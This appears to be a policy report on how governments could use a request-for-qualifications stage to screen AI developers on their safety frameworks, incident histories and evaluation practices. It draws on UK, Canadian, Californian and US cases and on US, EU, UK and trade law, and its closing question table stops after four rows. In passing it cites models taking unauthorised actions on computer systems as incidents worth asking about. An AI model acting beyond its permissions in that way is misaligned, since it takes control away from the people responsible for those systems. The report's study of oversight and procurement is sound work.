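# Screening AI Developers on Safety Practice Before Bids: What a Request for Qualifications Could Filter Out

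## How a qualification stage works in procurement

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. In a simple purchase, the buyer publishes its needs, any supplier may submit a priced offer, and the best offer wins. For larger or riskier purchases, many buyers examine the suppliers before considering any offers. They start by issuing a request for qualifications (RFQ), a call for evidence that a supplier is fit to do the work. ("RFQ" can also mean "request for quotation", which is a request for prices.) Only the suppliers who pass, called the shortlist, may answer the request for proposals (RFP), the call for full, priced bids.

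Buyers already use the qualification stage to check solvency, insurance and data security. In principle, they could also use it to check how an AI model's developer, the organisation that trains the model, handles safety. No government appears to run a full check of this kind, though governments do buy AI in two stages.

### The steps of a two-stage purchase

In October 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) set out to buy an AI tool to help local planning officers decide householder applications. They valued the purchase at up to £10 million.

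A purchase like this usually starts with market research. Virginia IT Agency's *Pre-RFP activities* recommends gathering data through a request for information or an RFQ when officials do not know what software exists or what it costs. The UK ministries did little of this. The tender notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2025), reports only high-level talks to verify that a solution was possible.

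Next came the pre-qualification questionnaire, the form on which suppliers answer the questions of the qualification stage. DSIT and MHCLG's *Procurement Specific Questionnaire for AI-Augmented Planning Decisions Tender* (2025) has 39 questions and a signed confirmation. The first 35 deal with identity, finances, data protection, security, conflicts of interest and exclusion grounds (facts such as a criminal conviction for which the law requires or allows a buyer to shut a supplier out). Most of these are pass/fail. The last four earn points: 40% of the score for experience with frontier AI, 25% for software development, 20% for the team and 15% for benefits to the UK's AI industry. The five suppliers with the highest scores would go through, on this planned timetable:

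| Planned date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 27 October 2025 | Ministries publish the notice and questionnaire |
| 28 November | Suppliers return their answers |
| 3 December | Ministries notify the shortlist and invite bids |
| 5 December to 2 January | Shortlisted suppliers build a demonstration, unpaid |
| 7 January 2026 | Suppliers submit priced bids |
| 13 January | Ministries announce the winner |
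| 22 January | Contract starts |

Between the last two dates is a standstill period of eight working days, during which losing bidders can object before the buyer signs. The decision actually came on 5 February. According to the award notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), all five shortlisted suppliers bid and Google Cloud won, at £6.9 million before tax.

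The ministries designed the purchase to run fast, which left little time to read the answers. Answers were due on a Friday afternoon and the shortlist letters on the following Wednesday. Each supplier could write about 4,600 words on the four scored questions alone. The ministries would have had to assess answers to any safety questions in the same three working days.

Under the University of Texas at Austin's *Request for Qualifications* (2012), the purchasing office and the department write the questions together, post them for at least two weeks, and give the answers to a team of subject experts who have signed conflict-of-interest statements. The university may then decide not to buy anything. The World Bank notes that some countries skip this stage and assess qualifications as part of an open bidding process.

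### Questions about the supplier, questions about the offer

Procurement officials distinguish selection questions, which assess the supplier, from award questions, which assess the tender. "Have you had a data breach in the past three years?" is a selection question, and "How long does your tool take to process an application?" is an award question. The UK government makes this distinction in *Guidance: Conditions of Participation* (2024), which calls the selection criteria conditions of participation. These conditions may cover only a supplier's legal and financial capacity and its technical ability to perform the contract, so any safety question asked at this stage must relate to one of those subjects.

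The UK government also requires officials to judge a qualified supplier's tender without reference to its score or rank from the qualification stage. A US federal highway rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *May pre-qualification standards be used as proposal evaluation criteria in the RFP?*, is similar but allows exceptions, including one for work that needs very specialised technical expertise.

This separation limits what a safety screen can do. In the planning purchase, the second stage gave 40% of the marks to the demonstration, 40% to written answers and 20% to price. A supplier that only just qualified in fifth place started that stage level with the one that came first. If a buyer asked about safety only in the RFQ, a developer with an excellent safety record would have no advantage in the second stage over one that had barely qualified. A buyer who wants to weigh safety against price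 has to ask about safety again in the RFP, this time for the product on offer.

The line between judging a supplier and judging what it offers is also harder to draw for AI than for bridges or buses. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that advises governments on buying, lists a vendor's track record and certifications alongside model accuracy and pricing in its checklist, *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*. A safety test result applies to one model, which the supplier may replace during the contract. Whether a developer tests every model before release, and lets outsiders test it too, is closer to a fact about the organisation, so it fits a qualification stage better.

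Buyers ask about the supplier before seeing prices for two reasons. An RFQ does not end in a contract, so the buyer does not need a price yet. Seeing prices can also bias judgments of quality. *Cognitive Biases in Government Procurement* (Dekel and Schurr, 2014) reports a survey and three controlled experiments, including the first on this question with procurement officials. Evaluators who could see the prices while they judged quality favoured the lower bidder. The bias disappeared when evaluators learned the prices only after judging quality.

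That is good evidence for hiding prices but weaker evidence for an RFQ, since a buyer could get the same protection in a one-stage purchase by keeping prices in a sealed envelope. Many AI assistants also have public list prices, so reviewers would often know roughly which suppliers are cheap. The advantage of an RFQ is that officials decide which suppliers are unfit before anyone can show them how much money those suppliers would save.

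### Choices in the design

A buyer has to decide whether each question is pass/fail or scored. A bad answer to a pass/fail question removes the supplier, however good its other answers are, while a bad answer to a scored question loses points that strong answers elsewhere can win back. The UK government warns officials to think very carefully about conditions, because a supplier that misses a single one cannot win the contract.

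In practice, pass/fail questions often leave room for judgement. DSIT and MHCLG, for example, asked suppliers whether they had had any significant security incidents in the past three years. Suppliers that answered "no" passed, and those that answered "yes" also passed if they explained how they had responded and officials found the explanation good enough.

In the guide to its model procurement law, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, distinguishes two ways to set the size of a shortlist. In "pre-qualification", every supplier that meets the criteria may bid. In "pre-selection", the buyer announces a maximum number of places in advance and, if too many suppliers meet the criteria, ranks them and takes the best. The planning purchase used pre-selection.

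A safety screen could give very different results depending on whether it sets a minimum standard or admits a fixed number of developers. A standard that every large developer meets excludes none of them. Limiting the number of places excludes some developers whenever there are more applicants than places, but whether a developer qualifies then depends on who else applied, and an acceptable one can miss out in a strong year.

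Buyers can run the qualification stage for one purchase or keep a standing list of suppliers that qualify once for many later purchases. The UK calls such a list a "dynamic market", and buyers who use one may still add conditions for each contract. A standing list saves buyers and suppliers from repeating paperwork, but an AI developer's qualification could become outdated if the developer releases several new models or rewrites its safety rules between joining the list and winning a contract.

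Finally, the buyer chooses how much proof to demand. The least demanding form is attestation, a signed statement by the supplier about itself. Much of the UK system relies on it. Suppliers enter their own details, including any exclusion grounds, on a central platform, and the Cabinet Office does not check them. The system deters false statements by punishing them afterwards. In the planning purchase, a supplier that misrepresented itself faced removal and a possible three-year ban from the authority's other contracts. For proven fraud, the ban could rise to five years and the supplier could be prosecuted.

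Evidence takes more work to provide. The same ministries asked for cybersecurity certificates and, where a supplier had them, two years of audited accounts. UK law lets a buyer require evidence that a third party can verify, as long as the requirement is proportionate, and the guidance on conditions gives bank data and credit ratings as examples. Financial claims are easy to verify this way because auditors and rating agencies already exist.

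### What buyers gain and what they pay

UNCITRAL recommends the stage for complex, high-value or highly specialised purchases, where reading each bid is slow and expensive. It says the stage also helps suppliers, because good ones hesitate to prepare a costly bid if the field is crowded and they may have to compete with unqualified rivals. In the planning purchase, for example, each shortlisted supplier had to commit a team to two weeks of unpaid work on a demonstration. Without a shortlist, every applicant would have done the same, and officials would have sat through an hour's presentation from each.

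A qualification stage adds a step and delay to a procurement, and the expense of answering deters some suppliers altogether. UNCITRAL treats the stage as an exception to open competition that buyers should justify case by case. Its argument is qualitative and does not estimate how many bidders a questionnaire deters.

Small firms probably suffer most. The UK government's *Guidance: Competitive Tendering Procedures* (2026) warns that needlessly complex procedures can deter them, and none of the five bidders for the planning tool was a small or medium-sized enterprise. The published figures do not show how many small firms applied, so it is unclear whether the questionnaire is the reason. Open Contracting Partnership's *Shortlist suppliers* advises buyers to take at least three suppliers through to evaluation.

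The University of Texas at Austin considers a request for qualifications valuable when many suppliers offer the same thing but vary widely in quality. AI only partly fits that description, because many firms sell AI products but far fewer train the most capable models. A strict screen on those developers could quickly rule them all out.

A qualification stage also has no effect when contracts are awarded without competition. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) cites data from the procurement intelligence firm Sell to State, which counted more than 280 AI deals that UK public bodies had signed without competition since Labour took office in 2024. Good Law Project is a campaign group arguing for a position, but even a much smaller count would mean that an RFQ could not cover a lot of AI spending.

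### What a safety version would ask, and whom

A safety version of the questionnaire would cover three subjects. One is the developer's safety framework, meaning its published rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what to do if it finds them. The buyer would ask whether the developer has a framework, what the framework commits it to, and whether it has kept those commitments.

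Another is the developer's incident history, the record of harmful or unauthorised events involving its models. This would include not only the data breaches and cyber attacks that DSIT and MHCLG asked about, but also events such as a model taking unauthorised actions on a computer system.

The remaining subject is evaluation practice, which covers the tests the developer runs before releasing a model and what it does with the results. It includes external evaluation, meaning testing or review by people who do not work for the developer. The planning questionnaire had no question on this or on safety frameworks.

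All three subjects concern the developer, which is often not the bidder. Governments frequently buy AI from a reseller, meaning a cloud company, systems integrator or software firm that bids with a model someone else trained. Four of the five bidders for the planning tool were consultancies or IT service firms. The winning bidder was Google Cloud's Irish-based company rather than Google's AI developer, DeepMind Technologies, which the award notice lists as an associated organisation alongside the AI firm Faculty Science. In UK procurement law, an associated organisation is one that a bidder relies on to meet the conditions of participation.

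A reseller can describe its own security and staff, but it can usually only answer questions about the developer's safety tests by passing on published documents or asking the developer. The developer may have little reason to help with a small contract.

### An imagined purchase

Suppose a US state agency wants an AI assistant to help its 20,000 staff draft letters, summarise case files and search internal policies. The assistant would need access to the agency's documents. Suppliers commonly sell such tools for a flat monthly fee per user, according to the DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025). At an assumed $30 per user per month, the agency would pay $7.2 million a year.

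After market soundings, the agency issues an RFQ and leaves it open for four weeks. The questionnaire has pass/fail questions on finances, legal standing and data security, then scored questions on safety frameworks, incident histories and evaluation practices. The agency shortlists at most five suppliers and sends them an RFP that allots 75 points to technical quality and 25 to price, the split in the DC handbook.

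The agency expects answers from developers that sell their own assistants, a cloud company that offers several developers' models, a large integrator, and a small software firm whose product runs on a rented model. Five officials, none of whom has tested a frontier model, will read the answers: two from procurement, two from IT security and one from the department whose staff will use the tool.

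## What existing AI supplier lists ask, and whom they turn away

Canada's AI Source List, which has run since January 2019, is the longest-running standing list of AI suppliers. It is also the closest existing thing to a safety screen, because applicants have to satisfy officials about their ethics as well as their experience. The UK government, a coalition of US state and local governments, and California have taken other approaches.

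### How Canada built its list

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the federal government's central purchasing department, spent several months preparing its list of AI suppliers. According to its *Artificial intelligence source list*, it published a request for information in June 2018, held an industry day with more than 130 participants in July and met suppliers one by one in September. Later that month it issued an Invitation to Qualify, Canada's name for an RFQ that fills a standing list.

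Answering the Invitation took work. CanadaBuys' *AI-IA Invitation to Qualify for Artificial Intelligence Source List*, the notice on the federal tender website, lists 13 amendments in six weeks, and officials answered at least 70 supplier questions. Any supplier that met all the mandatory requirements would get a place on the list, which makes the process pre-qualification in UNCITRAL's terms.

PSPC had received 87 responses when the Invitation closed on 5 November 2018, and it published the list on 15 January 2019. Its evaluators had about ten weeks, while the UK ministries allowed themselves three working days for the planning tool. A longer evaluation is easier with a standing list because no single project is waiting for the result.

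Being listed only lets a supplier compete for contracts. When a department needs an AI system, it invites bids from suppliers on the list. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Procurement Environmental Impact Capability Solution*, for example, announced a coming RFP addressed only to listed suppliers. The government awarded the first contract through the list in July 2019, and the Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list* names nine departments that have used the list since, including those for health, immigration and transport.

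### What a supplier has to show

Applicants had to prove to an interdisciplinary panel that they were competent in AI ethics and implementation and had access to talent, according to the OECD's *Hello, World* (2019), a survey of how governments use AI.

The implementation requirement is the most precise. Canada sorts suppliers into three bands, which set the largest contract each supplier may win. At launch, a supplier needed one successful AI project for band 1, three for band 2 and five for band 3, according to BrainStation's news article *Government of Canada Launches AI Supplier Framework*.

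Officials applied this strictly. CanadaBuys' *AI-IA Artificial Intelligence Source List*, the notice for later rounds, requires every project to fall within the past three years, be complete by the closing date and come with at least one reference. Work as a subcontractor counts. One applicant asked officials to compare a firm that had finished five one-month projects with one that had completed three of the four milestones in a single year-long project. Officials replied that milestones do not count as separate projects. The first firm could therefore enter the top band, but the second could not yet use its project to enter any band.

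A rule like this is easy to check, since an official can count the projects and phone the references. But it measures the number of projects better than their difficulty, and a customer's acceptance of the work doesn't establish that the system was safe.

The ethics requirement is much looser. As BrainStation described it, a supplier had to give examples of how it handles ethics when delivering AI, including experience in "applying frameworks, methods, guidelines or assessment tools to test datasets and outcomes". A consultancy could probably meet this by describing how it checked a client's data for bias on an earlier job. It would not have to say who trained the underlying model, whether anyone had tested it for dangerous capabilities, or what had gone wrong with it before.

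The requirement made sense in 2018. The Invitation covered predictive modelling, chatbots and other "machine interactions", and the automation of office decisions. Suppliers mostly built such systems for one customer and one task, so harm was likely to arise in the project's data and outcomes. The requirement fits less well when a supplier resells access to a general-purpose model, because another company made the most important decisions before the project began. PSPC has since reissued the Invitation, and the wording may have changed.

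Officials also had little to measure the answers against. IT World Canada reported in 2018 that the government's chief information officer, Alex Benay, expected to release an ethical framework for AI in the autumn, after the call to suppliers had closed, so applicants described their ethical practices before they could read the framework. A buyer that asks about safety frameworks today would have a similar problem unless it first decided what a good one contains.

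A third requirement was to list all foreign criminal charges and convictions that might resemble the offences in the government's integrity policy. Applicants had to do this for themselves, their affiliates and their proposed first-tier subcontractors. This is the only requirement that clearly extends beyond the bidder. A reseller that named a model developer as a first-tier subcontractor would have to declare that developer's charges too. But an AI model can do a lot of damage without anyone bringing a criminal case, and applicants would not have to declare that damage.

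### How many suppliers Canada refused

Of the 87 suppliers that responded in 2018, 74 (85%) qualified. PSPC's account does not explain why the other 13 did not, so it is unclear whether any failed on ethics or all of them only lacked a finished project. A Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat *Question Period Note* (2019), a briefing for the responsible minister, says that officials qualified suppliers on their "experience, skills and ethical AI practices" and that 46 of the 74 were Canadian, but it does not mention the refusals.

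The list has more than tripled since then. It had 82 suppliers in early 2020 and 121 by the final update to the old notice, and a government page later gave the number as 145. In October 2026 it had 246 entries, one of which looks like a duplicate. The updates name the suppliers that were admitted but give no refusal rate for later rounds.

The 85% pass rate covers only firms that applied, so it may understate how many suppliers the screen keeps out. Firms can read the requirements in advance, and one with no completed AI project had no reason to spend time on an application. Suppose 50 such firms stayed away in 2018. Together with the 13 refusals on record, the requirements would then have kept out 63 of 137 interested suppliers, or 46%. The number 50 is invented, and nobody seems to have published a real one. The growth of the list is equally hard to interpret, since the number of firms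 selling AI has also grown.

Instead of refusing a supplier with a short record, Canada can also admit it to band 1 and let it move up as it finishes more projects. Solana Networks, an Ottawa software firm, was in band 1 in the first quarter of 2020 and in band 3 by the second. Novacene AI took several years to make the same move.

Bands could work for safety questions too. A buyer might let developers with little evidence of safe practice compete for low-risk work and reserve sensitive work for those with stronger evidence. These bands would need to be based on something other than contract price, which is a poor guide to potential harm. A C$500,000 contract for an AI agent with access to tax records could do more harm than a C$10 million contract for a translation tool.

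### Who is on the list

The Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* also shows whether each supplier has signed a voluntary commitment on ethical AI. A count of the October 2026 version gives these totals:

| Band | Largest contract, before tax | Projects required at launch | Suppliers | Signed | "Not yet" | "No" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
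| 1 | C$1 million | 1 | 64 | 19 | 34 | 11 |
| 2 | C$4 million | 3 | 68 | 11 | 35 | 22 |
| 3 | C$37.5 million | 5 | 113 | 38 | 51 | 24 |
| Not shown | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 246 | 68 | 120 | 58 |

Small firms have had little trouble getting onto the list. The government classes 119 of the entries, nearly half, as startups, although that label also covers Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own large language models. The low entry requirement for band 1 was meant to help small firms, and PSPC later raised that band's ceiling from C$500,000 to C$1 million. However, being listed does not guarantee revenue, and the list does not show who wins the contracts.

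Nearly all the suppliers are consultancies or software companies, and few train large models. Those that do, or whose parent companies do, include Cohere, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM, all in band 3. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, most likely because they never applied rather than because Canada rejected them.

Some AI developers may have had little reason to apply, because cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon sell other developers' models alongside their own, so a department can get many of those models through a supplier that is already listed. The terms may also have deterred some developers. BrainStation reported that the original Invitation required suppliers to let the government reverse-engineer the AI systems it bought or derive source code from them. PSPC replaced the contract terms with simpler ones shortly before the deadline. It is unclear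 whether that clause survived, but even the possibility could deter a developer whose main asset is its model.

When a department buys such a developer's model through a listed reseller, the panel has assessed only the reseller's ethics.

### Canada's voluntary commitment

Under the "ethical AI" commitment in the table, a supplier promises only to ask its government clients for the results of their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, so that it can take suitable steps to reduce the risks. Canadian federal departments use this tool to estimate how an automated system could affect citizens. The supplier promises nothing about how it builds or tests its own products.

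A supplier only has to send an email to sign the commitment, which is not legally binding. Signing does not change a supplier's place on the list, and the government has said it will not consider signatures when it evaluates bids or awards contracts.

Of the 246 entries, 68 (28%) show a signature. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Palantir signed, while Google Cloud and Cohere are marked "not yet". A missing signature means little, because suppliers get no reward for signing and face no penalty for ignoring the request, so many may never have thought about it.

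The difference between "no" and "not yet" probably means even less. Of the first 64 entries, 57 are marked "no" and none "not yet". Of the other 182, 120 are marked "not yet" and only one "no". Most likely, officials changed the label at some point, since it is hard to see why firms in one part of the table would refuse outright while firms in the other part hesitated.

A state agency could easily repeat this mistake. If it asked developers whether they had a safety framework but gave the answer no weight, it would learn mainly which of them had staff to fill in optional forms. A buyer that wants to use a commitment to distinguish between suppliers has to at least state the consequences of signing it and of breaking it.

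### Questions for each purchase and each product

The UK's AI purchasing system, RM6200, includes ethics questions that individual buyers can choose to use. *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers* expects suppliers to follow the government's data ethics framework, reduce bias, build systems with diverse teams and be open about how they built them. It also calls for results that people can interpret and explain, including through audits.

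The document offers screening questions that buyers "could" add to an invitation to tender when the purchase has an ethical side. Officials can match the questions to the job, so someone buying a spelling checker can skip questions that a buyer of a benefits system should ask. But someone has to notice the ethical side first. Because the questions are part of the invitation to tender, suppliers face them only after joining the system, and their answers don't determine who gets in.

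The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, has written a standard form called the AI FactSheet. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, describe it as 23 open-ended questions about an AI system's design, data, evaluation, performance and governance. More than 600 public bodies belong to the coalition, which keeps a public registry of completed forms that officials can search before they buy. Some governments require the form in procurement, and others ask for it in early conversations with a vendor.

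In practice, vendors must complete the form to join the coalition or sell to its members. But the coalition's reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete, and they leave each government to judge the answers' accuracy and quality. A vendor could therefore describe weak testing in full and still appear in the registry.

Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Governments wanted the forms for due diligence and risk assessment, but vendors often treated them as marketing or a low-risk chore. Many answers lacked the detail on design, evaluation and governance that officials needed. The researchers still thought the form was useful for starting a conversation, if interviews, tests or outside reviews followed.

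The interviews show only how small AI vendors respond to a questionnaire. All nine vendor participants worked for organisations with 200 people or fewer that sold products such as survey analysis and tools for evaluating proposals. A frontier developer has more staff to write answers, more lawyers to cut material from them, and often a long published document to cite.

Because the FactSheet describes one AI system, most of its questions are closer to award questions than to selection questions. A buyer could still adapt some of them, for example by changing "How did you evaluate this system?" to "How do you evaluate every system before release, and who outside the company sees the results?"

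### California's order

California has gone further than the others towards asking AI companies about themselves, at least on paper. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* on 30 March 2026, and three of its provisions concern who may sell to the state.

First, the order gave the state's general services and technology departments 120 days, until late July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would attest to and explain their policies and safeguards for protecting public safety and preventing misuse of their technology. The order gives three examples of what the certifications should cover: illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias in models, and violations of civil rights and liberties.

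These are mostly harms that people cause with AI or suffer from its decisions. The order does not mention models that help people build weapons or that act without permission. But its list of examples is open-ended and "public safety" is a broad phrase, so the departments could reasonably ask about dangerous capabilities under the order. A developer could then answer by describing its safety framework.

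Requiring an explanation is better than requiring a bare attestation, because almost any company can truthfully state that it has a policy against misuse, and an explanation at least gives officials something to compare. But the order only asked for recommendations, limited to certifications that fit existing procurement law, and did not bring any certification into force.

Second, the order asked another state agency to recommend reforms to California's rules on contractor responsibility, including its powers to suspend companies or declare them ineligible. The reforms are meant to keep the state from contracting with any company that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This would work like an exclusion ground with a high threshold, because a company that settles a lawsuit usually avoids a finding against it, and many incidents never reach a court.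 The UK planning questionnaire set a lower threshold by asking about any significant security incident in the past three years.

The remaining provision requires California's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer concludes that the designation is improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can easily keep buying from that company. A state agency that copied federal exclusions into its own RFQ without checking them could therefore conflict with the governor's policy.

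### How far the schemes reach into safety

Evaluation practice gets the most attention of the three safety subjects. Canada asked for experience in testing datasets and outcomes, and the FactSheet has questions on evaluation methods and performance. Both cover how well a particular system performs and whom it might treat unfairly. Neither is designed to show whether a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release or lets outsiders do so.

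The schemes cover incident history only where it has led to a legal case, so they would otherwise miss a record of harmful or unauthorised behaviour by a developer's models. Canada asks about criminal charges and convictions, and California may exclude companies on the basis of court findings. None of these schemes is known to require a safety framework, although California's certifications could end up requiring something similar.

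The only published count of refusals is Canada's figure of 13 from 2018. No supplier is publicly known to have been refused a place on any of these lists because of its ethics or safety practices.

Copying Canada's supplier list would do little to help the state agency that wants an assistant for its 20,000 staff. At $7.2 million a year, the contract would fall in the top band. A developer, a cloud company and a large integrator could all show five finished projects and a few examples of bias testing. The small software firm might not have five projects, so the list could exclude only the newest bidder, even if that firm rents the same model as the integrator.

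## What buyers may lawfully ask, and of whom

Canada took little legal risk when it asked suppliers to prove that they had finished AI projects, because procurement law almost everywhere lets a buyer check experience. Questions about safety practice are riskier, because a public buyer that removes a supplier over a bad answer may have to defend the question to a court or a protest body.

A buyer can generally reject a supplier lawfully for either of two reasons: the supplier lacks the ability to perform the contract, or its past conduct makes it a risk for any public contract. The UK Government's *Guidance Exclusions* likewise distinguishes exclusion grounds, which concern a general risk of failure, from the ability to meet a particular requirement. Asking how a developer tests its models fits the first reason, and asking about past incidents may fit the second. Asking whether the company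 is responsible in general fits neither very well.

### US federal rules

US federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), whose Part 9 covers contractor qualifications. The council in charge of the FAR released a rewritten Part 9 on 15 August 2025, according to a law firm's summary, Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has used the new text since 3 November 2025 under a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from the codified rules for a whole category of purchases. Final rules have not yet been issued.

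The new text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, allows an agency to award a contract only to a "responsible" contractor. The contractor must show, among other things, that it has enough money, a satisfactory performance record, a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics, and the necessary organisation, controls and skills. The last standard includes quality assurance and "safety programs applicable to materials to be produced or services to be performed". An official could argue that this phrase covers the tests a developer runs on a model before selling it, although the drafters probably had factories and building sites in mind and nobody seems to have made the argument yet.

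The older rules, reproduced in Chan Robles' *48 C.F.R. Part 9—Contractor Qualifications*, explicitly let officials write "special standards of responsibility" when a purchase needed unusual expertise. Officials developed these standards with the help of specialists and applied them to every bidder. The rewrite leaves that paragraph blank, while the codified *Part 9* (2026) still lists it. Schwabe describes the rewrite as mostly shortening the rules and putting them in plain language, so the deletion probably doesn't forbid special standards. But an official who wrote one for AI safety would no longer have a rule to cite.

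The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 is a bigger obstacle. It requires "full and open competition", meaning that every responsible source may submit an offer. A federal agency therefore usually can't invite bids from only the top five candidates, as the UK ministries did. It can ask for qualifications early and warn weak candidates that they are unlikely to win, but those candidates may bid anyway. Congress has authorised binding shortlists for some purchases, such as contracts that combine design and construction, but there appears to be no comparable exception for AI.

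A supplier that objects to a requirement can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which asks whether a requirement that restricts competition is reasonably necessary to meet the agency's needs. GAO accepts "definitive responsibility criteria", which are specific and objective standards for measuring a bidder's ability to perform, such as a minimum number of years' experience. A buyer could write "has tested at least three earlier models for hacking ability before release" as one of these criteria, but "takes safety seriously" would be too vague.

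Stricter rules apply if an agency wants suppliers or products to pass a test before award, which the FAR calls a "qualification requirement". The head of the agency must first explain in writing why the requirement is necessary and why suppliers must meet it before award, estimate what the testing will cost them, and list everything they must satisfy. The requirement must be the least restrictive one that serves the purpose. A supplier not on the approved list can still compete if it shows it will meet the standard by the award date.

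The agency must also re-examine a qualified product if it changes enough to put the earlier result in doubt. For an AI assistant, that could mean re-examining it after every major model update.

The rewritten Part 9 also leaves unclear how many suppliers an agency may question before bidding. It directs officials to consider gathering information on responsibility before they issue an RFP, especially for research and development. But the same paragraph limits such requests to the low bidder or those "in range for award", and nobody has bid at that point. If an agency finds a small business not responsible, it must refer the case to the Small Business Administration, which can overrule the agency.

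None of this binds the state agency in the imagined purchase, which would follow its state's procurement code. State codes also generally reserve contracts for responsible bidders, but their rules on shortlists differ, so the agency's lawyers would have to check the state's rules before the RFQ went out.

### EU rules

The EU allows shortlists but puts tighter limits on what buyers may ask. Article 58 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) limits selection criteria to suitability to pursue the profession, financial standing, and technical and professional ability. Every requirement must be appropriate for performing the contract, and related and proportionate to its subject matter.

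Article 60 also limits the evidence a buyer may demand to a fixed list. For technical ability, the list includes a description of the supplier's measures for ensuring quality and its research facilities. A developer's pre-release testing fits this category quite well.

A bare requirement to have a safety framework fits less well. According to recital 97 of the directive, criteria on "general corporate policy" lack the required link to the subject matter, so a buyer may not require bidders to have a particular social or environmental responsibility policy. The recital concerns award criteria and contract conditions, but the EU's Court of Justice has been strict about selection too. In 2012 it ruled against the Netherlands because the province of North Holland, when buying coffee machines, had required bidders to meet criteria for sustainable purchasing and socially responsible business, which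 was not a permitted test of technical ability under the directive then in force.

A safety framework is more technical than a statement about responsible business, because it describes tests and what happens after a bad result. A buyer could rely on that difference to defend a question about the framework, but the question would have a much better chance of being lawful if it asked about the tests themselves rather than whether the document exists.

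Under Article 57, a buyer must exclude a supplier convicted of certain crimes, such as fraud or corruption. It may exclude one for "grave professional misconduct, which renders its integrity questionable", or for serious failures under an earlier public contract that led to termination, damages or a comparable sanction. A model's bad behaviour does not obviously make its developer guilty of professional misconduct. The case for misconduct is stronger if the developer knew about an incident and hid it. Lying about the incident in the questionnaire is a separate ground for exclusion.

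These rules may change, but not soon. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the current directives, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. Selection criteria would become optional in some procedures. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), which analyses a July draft, notes that if a buyer set none, it would have to admit everyone not subject to a mandatory exclusion ground. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* confirms that environmental and social considerations would still have to be linked to the subject matter.

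The proposal might still help with some safety questions. Throughout a purchase, buyers would have to consider risks such as cyber-attacks, espionage and foreign interference, and they could exclude bidders over them. Questions about a model's hacking ability, or how well a developer guards its models against theft, would fit that list better than questions about bioweapons or loss of control.

*Public Procurement Act* (2026), a note from the Italian builders' association ANCE, gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for concluding negotiations. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* adds that the regulation would apply only two years after entering into force. The 2014 directive will therefore probably govern purchases until about the end of 2029, or later if the negotiations take longer.

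### UK rules

UK law restricts conditions of participation to capacity and technical ability, and sets two further limits that matter for AI. A buyer that requires a particular qualification must accept equivalents. A buyer that runs a dynamic market, or standing list, may not change the membership conditions while the market lasts. A market that opened in 2026 would therefore keep its 2026 safety questions until it closed, although buyers could add newer ones to individual contracts.

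The UK's exclusion grounds are broader than the EU's. Under Schedule 7 of the *Procurement Act 2023* (2023), professional misconduct includes a serious breach of ethical or professional standards that apply to the supplier, "whether those standards are mandatory or not". Suppose a developer promises in a published safety framework to test every model for bioweapons risk, then skips the test without disclosing it. A UK buyer could argue for exclusion even though no law required the promise. The developer could reply that a document it wrote for itself isn't a professional standard, and it is hard to predict who would win. The buyer would also have to show that the problem was continuing or likely to happen again.

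A minister can also put a supplier on a central debarment list after an investigation. Public buyers must exclude a supplier listed on a mandatory exclusion ground, and may exclude one listed on a discretionary ground, such as professional misconduct. The supplier gets eight working days' notice, during which it can ask a court to suspend the decision. Being listed could harm a developer far more than failing one questionnaire, so the government would need strong evidence before listing a developer over its safety practices.

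### Trade law

The United States, the EU, the UK and Canada have joined the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement (GPA), which opens many larger government contracts to suppliers from the other members. Article VIII allows only conditions for participation that are "essential" to ensure that a supplier has the legal and financial capacity and the commercial and technical ability to do the work. That word is stricter than "appropriate", which EU law uses, or "proportionate", which UK law uses.

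Under the GPA, buyers may also exclude a supplier if there is evidence of, for example, false declarations, serious failures under earlier contracts, or professional misconduct. They must judge a supplier's ability on its business inside and outside their own country, so a US agency couldn't count only the tests that a developer had run with US evaluators. A separate article allows measures necessary to protect public safety. A government could invoke it for dangerous AI, but if it were buying an office assistant, it would have to explain how that purchase created the danger.

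### Six questions

The table applies these rules to six possible questions for the state agency's assistant, as if a federal, EU or UK buyer were asking them. It assumes that the buyer excludes a supplier that gives a bad answer, but only after giving it a chance to explain. No court or protest body is known to have ruled on questions like these, so the verdicts are inferences from the legal texts.

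| Question | US federal | EU | UK | GPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a public body ended a contract with you because your AI system failed? | Likely lawful | Likely lawful | Likely lawful | Likely lawful |
| Do you test the kind of model you would supply for dangerous behaviour before release? | Likely lawful | Likely lawful | Likely lawful | Likely lawful |
| Have you had a serious incident in 24 months? | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
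| Do you have a safety framework? | Arguable | Likely unlawful | Arguable | Arguable |
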